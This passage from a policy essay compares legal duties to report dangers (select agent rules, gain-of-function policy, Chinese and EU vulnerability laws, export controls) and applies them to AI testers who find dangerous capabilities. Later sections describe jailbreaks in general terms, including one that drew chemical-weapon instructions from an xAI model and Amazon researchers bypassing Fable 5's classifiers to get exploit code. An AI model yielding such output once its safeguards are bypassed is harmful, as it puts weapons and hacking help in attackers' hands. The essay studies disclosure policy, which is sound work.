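Congress passed the underlying law in 2002, after the anthrax letters of 2001. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) regulate agents that threaten people, under Part 73 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Agriculture Department, applies matching rules to agents that threaten animals or plants. The Part 73 list, in eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, has 36 entries for agents that threaten people and eight for agents that the two agencies regulate jointly.

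Nobody may possess, use or transfer a listed agent without registering, unless an exemption applies. A registration lasts up to three years and covers one location and specific agents and activities. The Attorney General must assess the security risk of everyone who will have access, and inspectors may visit without notice.

Three kinds of experiment also need advance approval: giving an agent a drug resistance it is not known to acquire naturally, if this could make the disease harder to control; making DNA that codes for the deadliest toxins; and combining the SARS virus with the one that causes COVID-19. The government therefore learns about this work before anyone knows the result.

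Other duties to report begin with an event or a discovery:

| What happens | First notice | Written form |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or loss of an agent | Immediately, to CDC or APHIS and the police | Within 7 days |
| Release outside containment, or exposure of a worker | Immediately, to CDC or APHIS | Within 7 days |
| A laboratory identifies one of the most dangerous agents, such as plague, Ebola or smallpox, in a diagnostic sample | Immediately, to CDC or APHIS | Within 7 days |
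| A laboratory identifies any other listed agent in a diagnostic sample | None | Within 7 days |

A laboratory must report a theft or loss even if it has already recovered the material. The Federal Select Agent Program, which CDC and APHIS run together, received no reports of theft, nine of loss and 273 of release in 2024, according to its annual report. One of the lost agents was later found, and the other eight losses were record-keeping errors. None of the releases caused illness or death, or spread outside a laboratory.

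These figures suggest that laboratories report many near misses. Nobody can count the releases that laboratories concealed. But the programme carried out 196 inspections that year, and an inspector can check a laboratory's inventory against the contents of its freezer.

### Laboratories that find a listed agent

A hospital cannot register in advance for whatever its patients might be carrying. Part 73 therefore exempts laboratories from registration for an agent in a sample they receive for diagnosis, as long as they do the following:

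1. Report the identification to CDC or APHIS, to whoever supplied the sample, and to any other authority that the law specifies.
2. Keep the agent secure, and report any theft, loss or release.
3. Transfer the agent to a laboratory that may hold it, or destroy it, normally within seven days of identifying it. For botulinum toxin and some staphylococcal toxins, the limit is 30 days.

The Federal Select Agent Program confirms that the reporting duty covers laboratories that have never registered. The duty applies even if nobody is to blame or the infection is natural. Federal law requires a report only once a laboratory has identified the agent, although state disease-reporting laws may require an earlier report. A laboratory that cannot identify the agent can usually send the sample to a better-equipped public laboratory.

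A laboratory that fails to report a select agent loses its exemption from registration and is then holding the agent unregistered. The Department of Health and Human Services can fine it, and knowingly possessing an agent without the required registration is a federal crime with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Because these penalties come from a licensing rule, a legislature that copied the reporting duty for AI would have to create a separate penalty, unless it also required a licence to hold a powerful model.

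The exemption does not cover someone who finds an agent outside a diagnostic sample. In July 2014, government scientists found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s in a storage room on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) campus. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), a proposed rule, counted at least 100 reports since 2003 from institutions that had discovered agents they were not registered to hold. Many of the samples belonged to researchers who had left, and some were labeled with obsolete names.

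CDC proposed that anyone who finds an agent in this way must report it immediately, whether or not they are registered. The final rule of December 2024 updated the list of agents but left CDC's other proposals for later, according to HHS's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024). In August 2026, the regulations still did not contain the proposed reporting duty. In September, the agencies sought comments on a new form for these reports (Learn Laws, *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, 2026).

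The form is partly meant to help the agencies assess violations, so someone who reports finding a vial might be giving them evidence against their own laboratory. It would be easier to destroy the vial and say nothing, and an AI tester can delete a transcript just as easily.

### Thomas Butler's missing plague samples

Biologists already knew of a report that had ended badly for the person who made it. In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, told the university that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory. The university called in the authorities, and dozens of FBI agents went to Lubbock to look for a possible bioterrorist. Within two days Butler signed a statement saying he had accidentally destroyed the vials, and the FBI arrested him. He later withdrew the statement, saying agents had persuaded him to sign it to calm the public.

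Prosecutors eventually brought 69 charges. In December 2003 a jury acquitted Butler of lying to the FBI about the vials and of most of the other charges about plague samples. It convicted him on 47 counts, three over a shipment of plague samples to Tanzania without an export licence and 44 over money, mainly payments from drug companies for clinical trials. He received two years in prison, and a federal appeals court upheld the convictions in 2005.

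Butler's report of the loss brought investigators into his laboratory, where they also examined his shipping records and contracts. The convictions did not punish him for reporting the loss, but a scientist deciding whether to report a missing vial would have to consider what else investigators might find.

A use restriction that covered only the report itself would not have helped Butler. One that also covered evidence found through the report might have, but it would also protect any researcher who reported a missing vial before an audit. A narrower rule could protect reporters from charges over the loss itself and over minor breaches of the select agent rules, while still allowing prosecution for fraud.

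It is uncertain how much the case discouraged other people from reporting. In August 2003 the presidents of the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine wrote to the Attorney General that they were concerned it might drive scientists away from research on bioterrorism. Both were sympathetic to scientists, and they were predicting an effect on research rather than measuring one on reporting. The new select agent rules also took effect in February 2003, a few weeks after Butler's report, so it would be hard to separate the effect of fear of prosecution from that of the burden of the rules.

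Reports did not stop, as CDC's count of 100 discoveries shows. But those reports came from institutions, which have lawyers and compliance offices. An individual whose inventory has a gap is in a weaker position. Butler's missing vials may have been a record-keeping error, as most of the losses reported in 2024 were.

### From the bird flu dispute to the 2024 policy

The select agent rules mainly control materials, but an experiment that looks harmless can also produce dangerous knowledge. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, announced that they had made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

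In December 2011 a federal board, which could only advise, asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that could help someone repeat two teams' flu experiments. The board reversed its position in March 2012, after the teams had revised their papers, and both journals published them that year. Meanwhile, flu researchers voluntarily halted such experiments until January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

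The teams had no clear duty to tell the government during the experiments that their results might be dangerous, so the argument began when the papers were nearly ready to print, even though nobody had concealed anything.

The government responded with policies on dual-use research, meaning research that could do good but could also be misused. A 2012 policy told federal agencies to review the work they funded on 15 listed pathogens and toxins. A 2014 policy extended oversight to universities and other institutions. Federally funded scientists working with any of the 15 had to alert their institution to possible dual-use concerns, according to The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released*. The penalty for ignoring the policy was the loss of federal funding.

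A further policy in 2017 sent the riskiest proposed experiments to a government panel. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported that the panel reviewed only a handful and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged. The panel saw only the proposals that funding agencies sent it, and those agencies had an interest in the research.

The Biden administration's 2024 policy merged these rules and covered more pathogens. It would require special review for more studies, but was narrower than an earlier proposal that had alarmed scientists, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research (experiments that make a pathogen more harmful) and called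 for a replacement policy within 120 days. Experts complained that the order's wording was vague and too broad, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

### The policy of July 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 policies on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It bars federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the research could also have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct agent.

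The principal investigator, the senior scientist on the project, has the duty to report an unexpected result. If at any time the research may meet the definition, the investigator must halt it immediately and, within 24 hours, notify the institution's designated contact, its review committee and the federal agency that funds the work. The word "may" makes this a low threshold, so the investigator cannot wait for certainty.

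The main sanction is loss of funding. An investigator or institution that fails to "recognize and report" such research may lose its current federal funding and be ineligible for life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy also refers to penalties under existing law. It tells agencies to make each recipient confirm that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. This would make it easier to use the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses, against a recipient who lied about compliance. Knowingly signing a false statement could therefore cost a scientist much more than honestly missing a danger, which would probably lead to the loss of a grant.

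Punishing a failure to recognise danger addresses a weakness in the chemical rule, under which a company that never looks has nothing to report. To support this, the policy requires investigators to state in writing whether their proposals meet the definition, and an independent review body may audit up to 25% of the "no" answers each year. An AI regulator could similarly audit a sample of the assessments in which developers found no dangerous capability.

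The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) found that federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research, except through the select agent rules. Under the new policy, an institution with federal life sciences funding must also report any dangerous gain-of-function research it funds from other sources, but only once a year. The policy only encourages institutions without such funding to adopt similar procedures.

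NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) stated that projects already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until NIH set its own requirements. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to add the policy's new terms to grants and contracts.

NIH also requires institutions it supports to report significant accidents in genetic engineering research within 30 days, or immediately for the more dangerous ones. This duty is also a condition of funding, but it covers laboratory accidents, not alarming results. A draft policy that NIH (2026) published in August would extend its biosafety rules to research with natural pathogens.

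### Why organisms are easier to list than capabilities

A list works well for organisms because plague bacteria are the same species in every laboratory. One laboratory can identify them with a test, and another can repeat the test and get the same result. Whether an AI model can help a beginner make a weapon depends on the beginner, the safeguards, the tools the model can use and how hard the tester tries, so two competent teams could test the same model and disagree.

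Officials also have fairly stable grounds for putting an organism on the list. They must by law consider how an agent affects human health, how contagious it is, and what treatments and vaccines exist. CDC used these criteria when it proposed removing three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that people usually catch from animals. Infection rarely kills, seldom passes between people and responds to antibiotics. The equivalent facts about an AI model can change in a week if somebody gives it a new tool or finds a better way to question it.

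Even so, the list is slow to change and leaves gaps. The law requires a review at least every two years, but the review that CDC opened in March 2020 did not produce a final list until December 2024. Developers release several generations of AI models in that time. The virus that causes COVID-19 is not on the list, although some hybrids of it with the SARS virus are. Removing an agent also removes the duty to report it. Before *Brucella* came off the list, one commenter warned CDC that the change would probably lead hospitals to stop reporting workers' exposure to it.

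The toxin rules are a closer comparison with AI because they set limits by amount. A researcher may hold up to 1,000 milligrams of ricin without registering, but only 1 milligram of botulinum toxin. To help set such limits, the Department of Homeland Security modelled how much damage an attacker could do with different quantities. A legislature could likewise set a threshold for a model's performance on a specified test, based on how much help an attacker would need. But measuring how much a model helps an attacker is harder than weighing ricin. Publishing a list of the exact tasks that matter most could also create an information hazard, whereas listing plague reveals little.

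The 2026 policy moved in the opposite direction, from listed pathogens to dangerous outcomes. It therefore covers unlisted organisms, including ones nobody has made yet, but it also makes the duty less predictable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, thought agencies could carry out the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. If biologists struggle to apply an outcome test to viruses they have studied for decades, AI testers will probably struggle more.

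A law could combine a list with an outcome test, as the 2014 policy did by covering research on listed agents according to the effects it might have. For AI, the law could list a few fields, such as biological weapons, and a few standard tests in each. A specified result on one of these tests would automatically trigger the duty to report. A more general duty would cover dangers not on the list, with lighter penalties for honest mistakes.

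### Does the contractor have to report?

The contractor's finding falls outside all these rules because neither an AI model nor the instructions it writes are a pathogen or toxin. Part 73 covers some genetic material, including nucleic acids that can produce an infectious select agent virus, but this means physical molecules, not sequence data.

The July 2026 policy does not impose a reporting duty on the contractor either. The contractor is not running a federally funded biology project, and the policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. The policy does apply if someone then proposes to use computational work to create or modify a dangerous agent. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) noted that the White House will convene a group to monitor developments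 where AI and biology meet, but the policy does not require AI developers or testers to send the group their findings.

A person who finds the danger in a transcript does not have to report it, but the contractor's position would change if they tested the model's instructions in a laboratory. Making a select agent virus would require registration, and knowingly making one without it could be a crime. If a federally funded biologist tried the model's advice on an unlisted virus and made it more transmissible, the 24-hour reporting duty could apply.

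The diagnostic rule would still suit outside testers better than most of the other models. A diagnostic laboratory, much like the contractor, examines something that belongs to someone else, and its report does not accuse anybody of wrongdoing. A law based on this rule would require the contractor to tell both the developer and the government as soon as testing identified a specified capability. It might also need the equivalent of a reference laboratory, where government testers could confirm a doubtful result.

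The duty to secure, transfer or destroy the agent would be harder to copy in AI law. The contractor can query the model but does not hold the weights, so only the developer could secure them. A hospital loses nothing by destroying a plague sample, but few developers would delete a model that was expensive to train. A legislature might instead require the developer to restrict access to the helpful-only version until officials had reviewed the finding.

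## Software vulnerabilities: reporting to vendors or to the state

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could exploit. People who find one tend to tell the vendor, the company that makes the software, because it can usually fix the flaw. American law leaves that choice to the finder. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their own products to the government. Since September 2026, the European Union has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting. These laws also create a risk that the recipient will exploit or leak the information, because a description of an unfixed flaw is as useful to an attacker as to a defender.

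### Coordinated disclosure

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw traditionally gives the vendor a few months to prepare a fix before publishing. If a flaw affects several vendors, a coordinator can contact them all. The CERT Coordination Center in the United States has done this since 1988, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026). The finder's freedom to publish puts pressure on the vendor, which may soon have to explain an unfixed flaw to its customers if it ignores the report.

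The American government learns about many flaws only when everyone else does. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study of China's rules published by the Atlantic Council, a think tank, argues that this matters little. It cites an estimate that vendors took nine days to patch a reported flaw in 2018 and 2019, and argues that the government has neither the authority nor the ability to defend private networks in that time. This argument is weaker for biological capabilities, because defences such as vaccines take far longer to prepare than a patch.

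### China's 48-hour rule

China's rules on reporting security vulnerabilities took effect on 1 September 2021. According to Duan and Xie's *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, a company that provides a hardware or software product must check a suspected flaw in it immediately, fix it promptly and report it within two days to a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). A company that refuses to correct a breach, or whose breach has severe consequences, faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $70,000). The rules encourage, but do not require, other organisations and individuals to report what they find.

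Some accounts describe a wider duty. Cary and Del Rosso write that companies must also report flaws in products they use, and the law-firm guide Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) applies the two-day duty to network operators. But Duan and Xie list no filing duty for operators, and Article 6 in HackerOne's English version of the *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* uses the word "encourages", which fits the narrower reading better.

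Independent researchers face strict limits on publication. They may not publish a flaw before the vendor has dealt with it, unless they assess it jointly with the vendor and report it to MIIT and the police ministry, which then handle publication. They may not exaggerate the danger or release tools for exploiting a flaw. During major national events, they need the police ministry's approval to publish anything about flaws in network products. They may not give unpublished details of a flaw to anyone overseas except the vendor.

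In China, researchers who want to publish a vulnerability must work with the vendor, which has two days to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The government can therefore collect researchers' discoveries without requiring the researchers themselves to report them.

### Alibaba and Log4j

In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud discovered a critical flaw in Log4j, free software that many programs use to record their activity. The company reported it on 24 November to the Apache Software Foundation, the American body that maintains Log4j. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology heard about the flaw from a third party on 9 December, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*. The ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud as a threat-intelligence partner for six months, the South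 China Morning Post reported. Alibaba Cloud said it had followed industry practice in telling Apache and had not at first realised how severe the flaw was, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba Concedes It Was Slow to Report Software Bug* (2021).

On the narrower reading of the rules, Alibaba had no duty to tell MIIT about the flaw, because Apache provided Log4j. MIIT could have argued that Alibaba's own cloud products contained Log4j, which would make Alibaba the provider of a flawed product. The reported penalty does not show whether Alibaba had a duty to report, since losing a partnership is not one of the penalties that Duan and Xie list. But a Chinese company that depends on MIIT's goodwill would probably now report to it even where the rules only encourage reporting.

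### Do the reports reach Chinese intelligence?

Cary and Del Rosso traced where a report can go after MIIT receives it. The rules require MIIT to share reports with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's national emergency response team for computer security. CNCERT/CC runs a database of flaws that it shares with partners. These include a military contractor linked to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem, as well as a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service.

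This shows that Chinese intelligence could get the reports, but not that it has used any particular one. Cary and Del Rosso could see little of MIIT's platform, which is open only to Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number, and they could not confirm who can read every report.

Other channels provide stronger evidence of misuse. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future compared publication dates in the Ministry of State Security's own database and concluded that the ministry had probably delayed publishing severe flaws so that its hackers could use them. Cary and Del Rosso estimate that partner companies give this database at least 1,955 flaws a year, a figure based on membership requirements rather than a count of submissions. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that leaked files from the Chinese security company i-Soon mention a request to the police ministry for flaws discovered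 at a hacking contest. A researcher who studied the files called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for that ministry.

These flaws may not have been reported under the two-day rule. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states more generally that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government. Microsoft observed Chinese hacking groups using a larger number of previously unknown flaws after the rule took effect. It thought the rule was a likely cause, but it had less than a year of data.

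The rule may also have reduced what defenders learn. CNCERT/CC's database published a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. One foreign company told Cary and Del Rosso that it was reporting flaws in its own products to MIIT but receiving no reports of flaws that others had found in them. Cary and Del Rosso infer that MIIT was not passing reports on to vendors. The drop in published flaws might also have occurred because researchers stopped looking for them or vendors were slow to fix them.

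Cary and Del Rosso see a possible benefit too. If Chinese security companies can read the reports, they can learn to detect attacks before a patch exists.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", which include most software and connected devices. Article 14 requires the manufacturer to report any flaw that someone is actively exploiting and any severe incident that affects the product's security. The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, specifies that the exploiter must be a malicious actor, so a researcher who demonstrates a flaw in good faith does not trigger the duty.

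The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that a flaw is being exploited, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report on the flaw is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available. All three reports go to the national response team where the manufacturer has its main EU establishment, and usually to ENISA at the same time. The national team then alerts its counterparts in other countries where the product is available.

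Manufacturers do not have to search their old products for exploited flaws, but a customer's complaint or a press report can start the 24-hour reporting period, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of turnover.

Outside finders may report voluntarily under Article 15. From December 2027, when most of the Act takes effect, importers and distributors must tell the manufacturer about any flaw they learn of, whether or not it has been exploited. If the product presents a significant cybersecurity risk, they must also tell the authorities immediately.

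| | Coordinated disclosure | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Nobody | The product's provider | The manufacturer |
| What | Any flaw the finder chooses | Any flaw in the provider's product | Actively exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| First deadline | None | 2 days | 24 hours |
| Recipient | The vendor, sometimes through a coordinator | MIIT | A national response team and ENISA |
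| Outside finders | May publish after a delay | Encouraged to report; strict limits on publication | May report voluntarily |

China's trigger is closer to a duty to report dangerous AI capabilities, because it applies even if the flaw hasn't hurt anyone. The EU's trigger produces fewer reports, which leaves less information to steal, but the authorities learn of a flaw only after an attacker has used it.

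### When the recipient is the danger

While the Act was a draft, cybersecurity experts asked the EU to change or drop the duty. Their letter, R Street's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), warned that dozens of agencies would share a live database of unfixed flaws, which spies could misuse and criminals could steal. They argued that knowing a flaw exists can be enough for a skilled person to reconstruct it. They wanted a ban on using reports for intelligence, surveillance or attack, and wanted companies to report only after a fix was public. Another open letter, EDRi's *Make vulnerability disclosure in the Cyber Resilience Act more secure, not less*, asked for limits on technical detail and warned that other countries might copy the EU.

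The final Act partly accommodated them. Before a fix exists, the manufacturer has to describe only the general nature of the flaw and the exploit, and can say how sensitive the information is. The national team may delay passing a report on, and in rare cases even ENISA receives only an outline. If no fix is available, officials may share the information only with those who need it. But the Act kept the 24-hour deadline, and its reporting provisions do not forbid offensive use of the reported flaws.

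Sending reports to a civilian body is another possible safeguard, but it helps only if the law also restricts everyone to whom that body passes them. China's MIIT is a civilian ministry, and Cary told The Record that China's arrangement was like making American companies report flaws to CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, and then telling the CIA and the National Security Agency to partner with CISA on the database. A complete ban on sharing reports of biological or nuclear capabilities with security agencies could defeat the purpose of reporting, because some of the people best able to judge the danger work there. A ban on offensive use would let those people see the reports while limiting what they could do with them.

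Such a ban would be hard to enforce, since an agency caught exploiting a reported flaw could say it had found the flaw itself. Recorded Future could detect the Chinese delays only because the publication dates were public, and the Ministry of State Security later removed its historical data. An independent inspector who could see when an agency received, shared and used each report could do a similar check without making the reports public.

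Limiting the detail in a report would be easier. A developer could name the model, the field, the test and the result, but leave out the prompts and the model's answers. Officials who doubted the result could examine the evidence on the developer's premises. That would take longer than reading a complete report, but officials would avoid collecting instructions for making weapons.

The risk of misuse also depends on what the report describes. Someone who reads about a software flaw may be able to attack anyone running that software, but someone who reads that an unreleased model can help make a weapon still needs access to the model. Such a report is more useful to a government that can demand that access or steal the model.

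### More reports than fixes

AI has made flaws much easier to find, but people still have to check and fix many of them. The security firm VulnCheck counted the entries in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its AI, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The ledger marked 217 as fixed and listed another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% had a recorded fix. Some of the others may be recent or trivial, and a maintainer can fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger.

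Even so, a backlog this large strains coordinated disclosure. If finders publish on schedule, attackers learn about flaws that nobody has fixed, but if they keep waiting, the unpublished reports become a valuable target for thieves. A Chinese-style duty to report every flaw would give the state a copy of the whole backlog without adding engineers to fix it.

The EU's narrower trigger should keep the number of reports down, but filing them still takes a lot of manual work. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, noted that the first version of the platform cannot connect automatically to companies' own systems, so staff must enter each notice through a website. The platform will not take voluntary reports until a later phase.

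### Why jailbreaks fit the system poorly

A jailbreak is an input that defeats a model's safeguards, for example by getting it to answer a question about weapons that it would normally refuse. It resembles a software vulnerability, and a developer can often block it. However, the model keeps the underlying capability, so anyone who finds another way around the safeguards can still use it.

Developers and outside testers disagree about how easy jailbreaks are to fix. Google believes that fixes need long-term work across several disciplines, and that a disclosure programme is therefore the wrong solution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who have both found jailbreaks, reply that some methods can block a whole class of them using only a few examples.

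One jailbreak may work on several companies' models. A single screenshot is weak evidence because the same model may answer the same prompt differently each time. There is no generally accepted scale of severity. Developers mostly rate the severity of reports themselves, and they have an interest in giving low ratings.

As of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete ways to report jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Both paid selected researchers through programmes covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, but required them to sign confidentiality agreements. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a jailbreak that had produced clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and received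 only an automated reply.

Anthropic has a more open programme for jailbreaks that unlock hacking help from its Fable 5 model, created after a reported jailbreak led to government action in June 2026. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the same terms for jailbreaks that unlock help with biological and chemical weapons. The case for letting finders publish is weaker for these jailbreaks, because a developer can block the jailbreak but cannot recall weapons instructions that someone has copied. Their proposal allows for this by keeping full prompts and harmful answers secret while letting researchers describe their work in general terms.

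### Coordinated reporting and safe harbours

Several groups have tried to adapt coordinated disclosure to AI. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes an independent panel to settle disputes about whether something is a flaw. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises a fuller plan that 34 specialists in computing, law and policy published in 2025. Finders would use a standard form to report which system has the flaw, how to reproduce it and, for harmful answers, how often they occur. A new coordination centre would send the report to every affected developer and, where appropriate, to government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay, which the centre could lengthen for sensitive flaws.

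The plan creates no legal duty to report. Its main protection for finders is a safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to take legal action against good-faith researchers unless there is evidence that they broke its rules of engagement. Researchers need this because testing for dangerous answers often violates a developer's terms of use, and broad bans on "reverse engineering" or automated data collection may cover ordinary research methods.

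A promise from one company does not bind other developers or public prosecutors, and the company writes the rules that researchers must follow to stay protected. The promise must also be made before testing starts, because the federal appeals court in the Uber case held that permission granted after a hack does not make the access lawful. A statute could protect researchers against every developer, but legislators would have to define good faith carefully, or a thief could claim to have been testing security.

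Part of the plan already exists in an early form. In July 2026 researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center. It depends on developers choosing to respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that one reason they might not is that a written record of a danger could later help someone sue them for negligence.

### The contractor's options

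None of these arrangements requires the contractor to report the biological capability to a government. The contractor can tell the developer, as in coordinated disclosure, but the confidentiality agreement forbids publishing the finding later, so the developer can ignore it without worrying that the contractor will make it public. The finding is also not a jailbreak, because the helpful-only model has no safeguards to defeat.

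The Chinese and European laws concern the security of products, and a model that explains how to make a weapon may still be secure against hackers. Even if an AI law copied them, the duty to report would fall on the developer. The Chinese rule would give the developer two days to report a capability after learning of it, while the European rule would require no report until someone used the capability maliciously, which could be too late for a biological weapon.

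The European Act does give finders one useful protection. Under Article 17, the "mere act of notification" does not increase the liability of whoever makes a report, including a voluntary one. If an AI law used the same words, the contractor could argue that the developer was barred from suing over a report to the authorities. But a court might decide that the words cover only liability for the danger itself, so a legislature would do better to mention confidentiality agreements explicitly.

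A safe harbour for outside researchers would not solve the contractor's problem, because the contractor already has permission to test the model but not to disclose the result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal comes closer. It would add an exception to testers' confidentiality agreements that lets them report to government bodies. But unless a statute required this exception, the contractor would have to rely on the developer to offer it before the work began.

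## Export controls and the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

Laws on incidents, chemicals and pathogens determine whether someone who discovers a danger must report it. US export rules mostly restrict sharing sensitive knowledge with foreigners, even inside the United States, and rarely require anyone to report it to the government. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used these rules to force two of Anthropic's models offline, after Amazon reported a way around the safeguards on one of them. Before Commerce lifted the restrictions, Anthropic promised to report malicious activity to the government.

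### What the rules forbid

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian products and knowledge that also have military uses. Information counts as "technology" if someone needs it to develop, produce or use a covered item. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination country, the recipient and the intended use. The control list includes technology for producing many dangerous pathogens and toxins. Exporters also need a licence for an unlisted item if they know the recipient will use it to make biological weapons. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

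Under the deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a biologist in Boston explains a controlled production method to a visiting Brazilian colleague, the conversation counts as an export to Brazil. Lawful permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign nationals.

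A deemed export requires a "release", meaning that the foreign national actually learns the technology. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in 2016 that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology alone is not one.

The rules do not cover published information, such as books, journal articles and websites that anyone can read. They also exclude research that scientists intend to publish, unless the scientists have accepted restrictions on publishing it. Someone might therefore need a licence to show a document to one foreign colleague but not to post it online for everybody. Excluding published information protects free speech, and requiring a licence would achieve little once foreign governments could read the information.

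### The few duties to report

Some encryption rules do require people to give the government information. A company that wants to export certain encryption products without an individual licence must first send BIS the products' technical details and wait 30 days. For some products, it must also report its sales twice a year. Programmers who post source code for non-standard encryption must email its web address to BIS and the National Security Agency if they want the code to count as published.

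These duties depend on the type of product, so they apply even if nobody has misused it, and the company doesn't have to judge how dangerous it is. A similar rule for AI could require developers to notify officials before releasing any model above a set level of ability. As under the EU's Article 52, officials would learn that the model existed, but not what a tester had found in it.

The State Department's arms export rules impose a broader duty. Section 126.1 of Title 22 of the Code of Federal Regulations lists countries to which the United States generally refuses to send arms, including China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Anyone who knows or has reason to know of a proposed or actual transfer of arms, or of technical data about them, to one of these countries must immediately inform the department.

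This duty is much stricter than the federal law on concealing felonies. It applies to "any person", it covers transfers that have not happened yet, and a person can breach it just by staying silent. It could apply to AI, because the department's arms list includes some genetically modified biological agents and technical data about them. An engineer who learned of a plan to send a model's designs for such an agent to China might have to report the plan. But the duty covers only transfers, so an engineer who learned only that the model could produce the designs would have nothing to report.

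Companies that break export rules generally do not have to report the violation. The Commerce and State Departments both encourage voluntary disclosure and reduce penalties for companies that disclose. Commerce also treats a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as a reason for a harsher penalty. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to report, even though failing to do so is not itself an offence. A legislature could take the same approach to AI, but it works only if there is an underlying violation to punish, and having a dangerous capability is not a violation.

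### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the public, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful hacking help. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin.

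The government already distrusted Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a dispute between the company and the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. Anthropic had also given an earlier Mythos model to a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China, though it cut off a telecoms company's access when the government asked. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

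Within two days of the launch, Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the discovery during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's.

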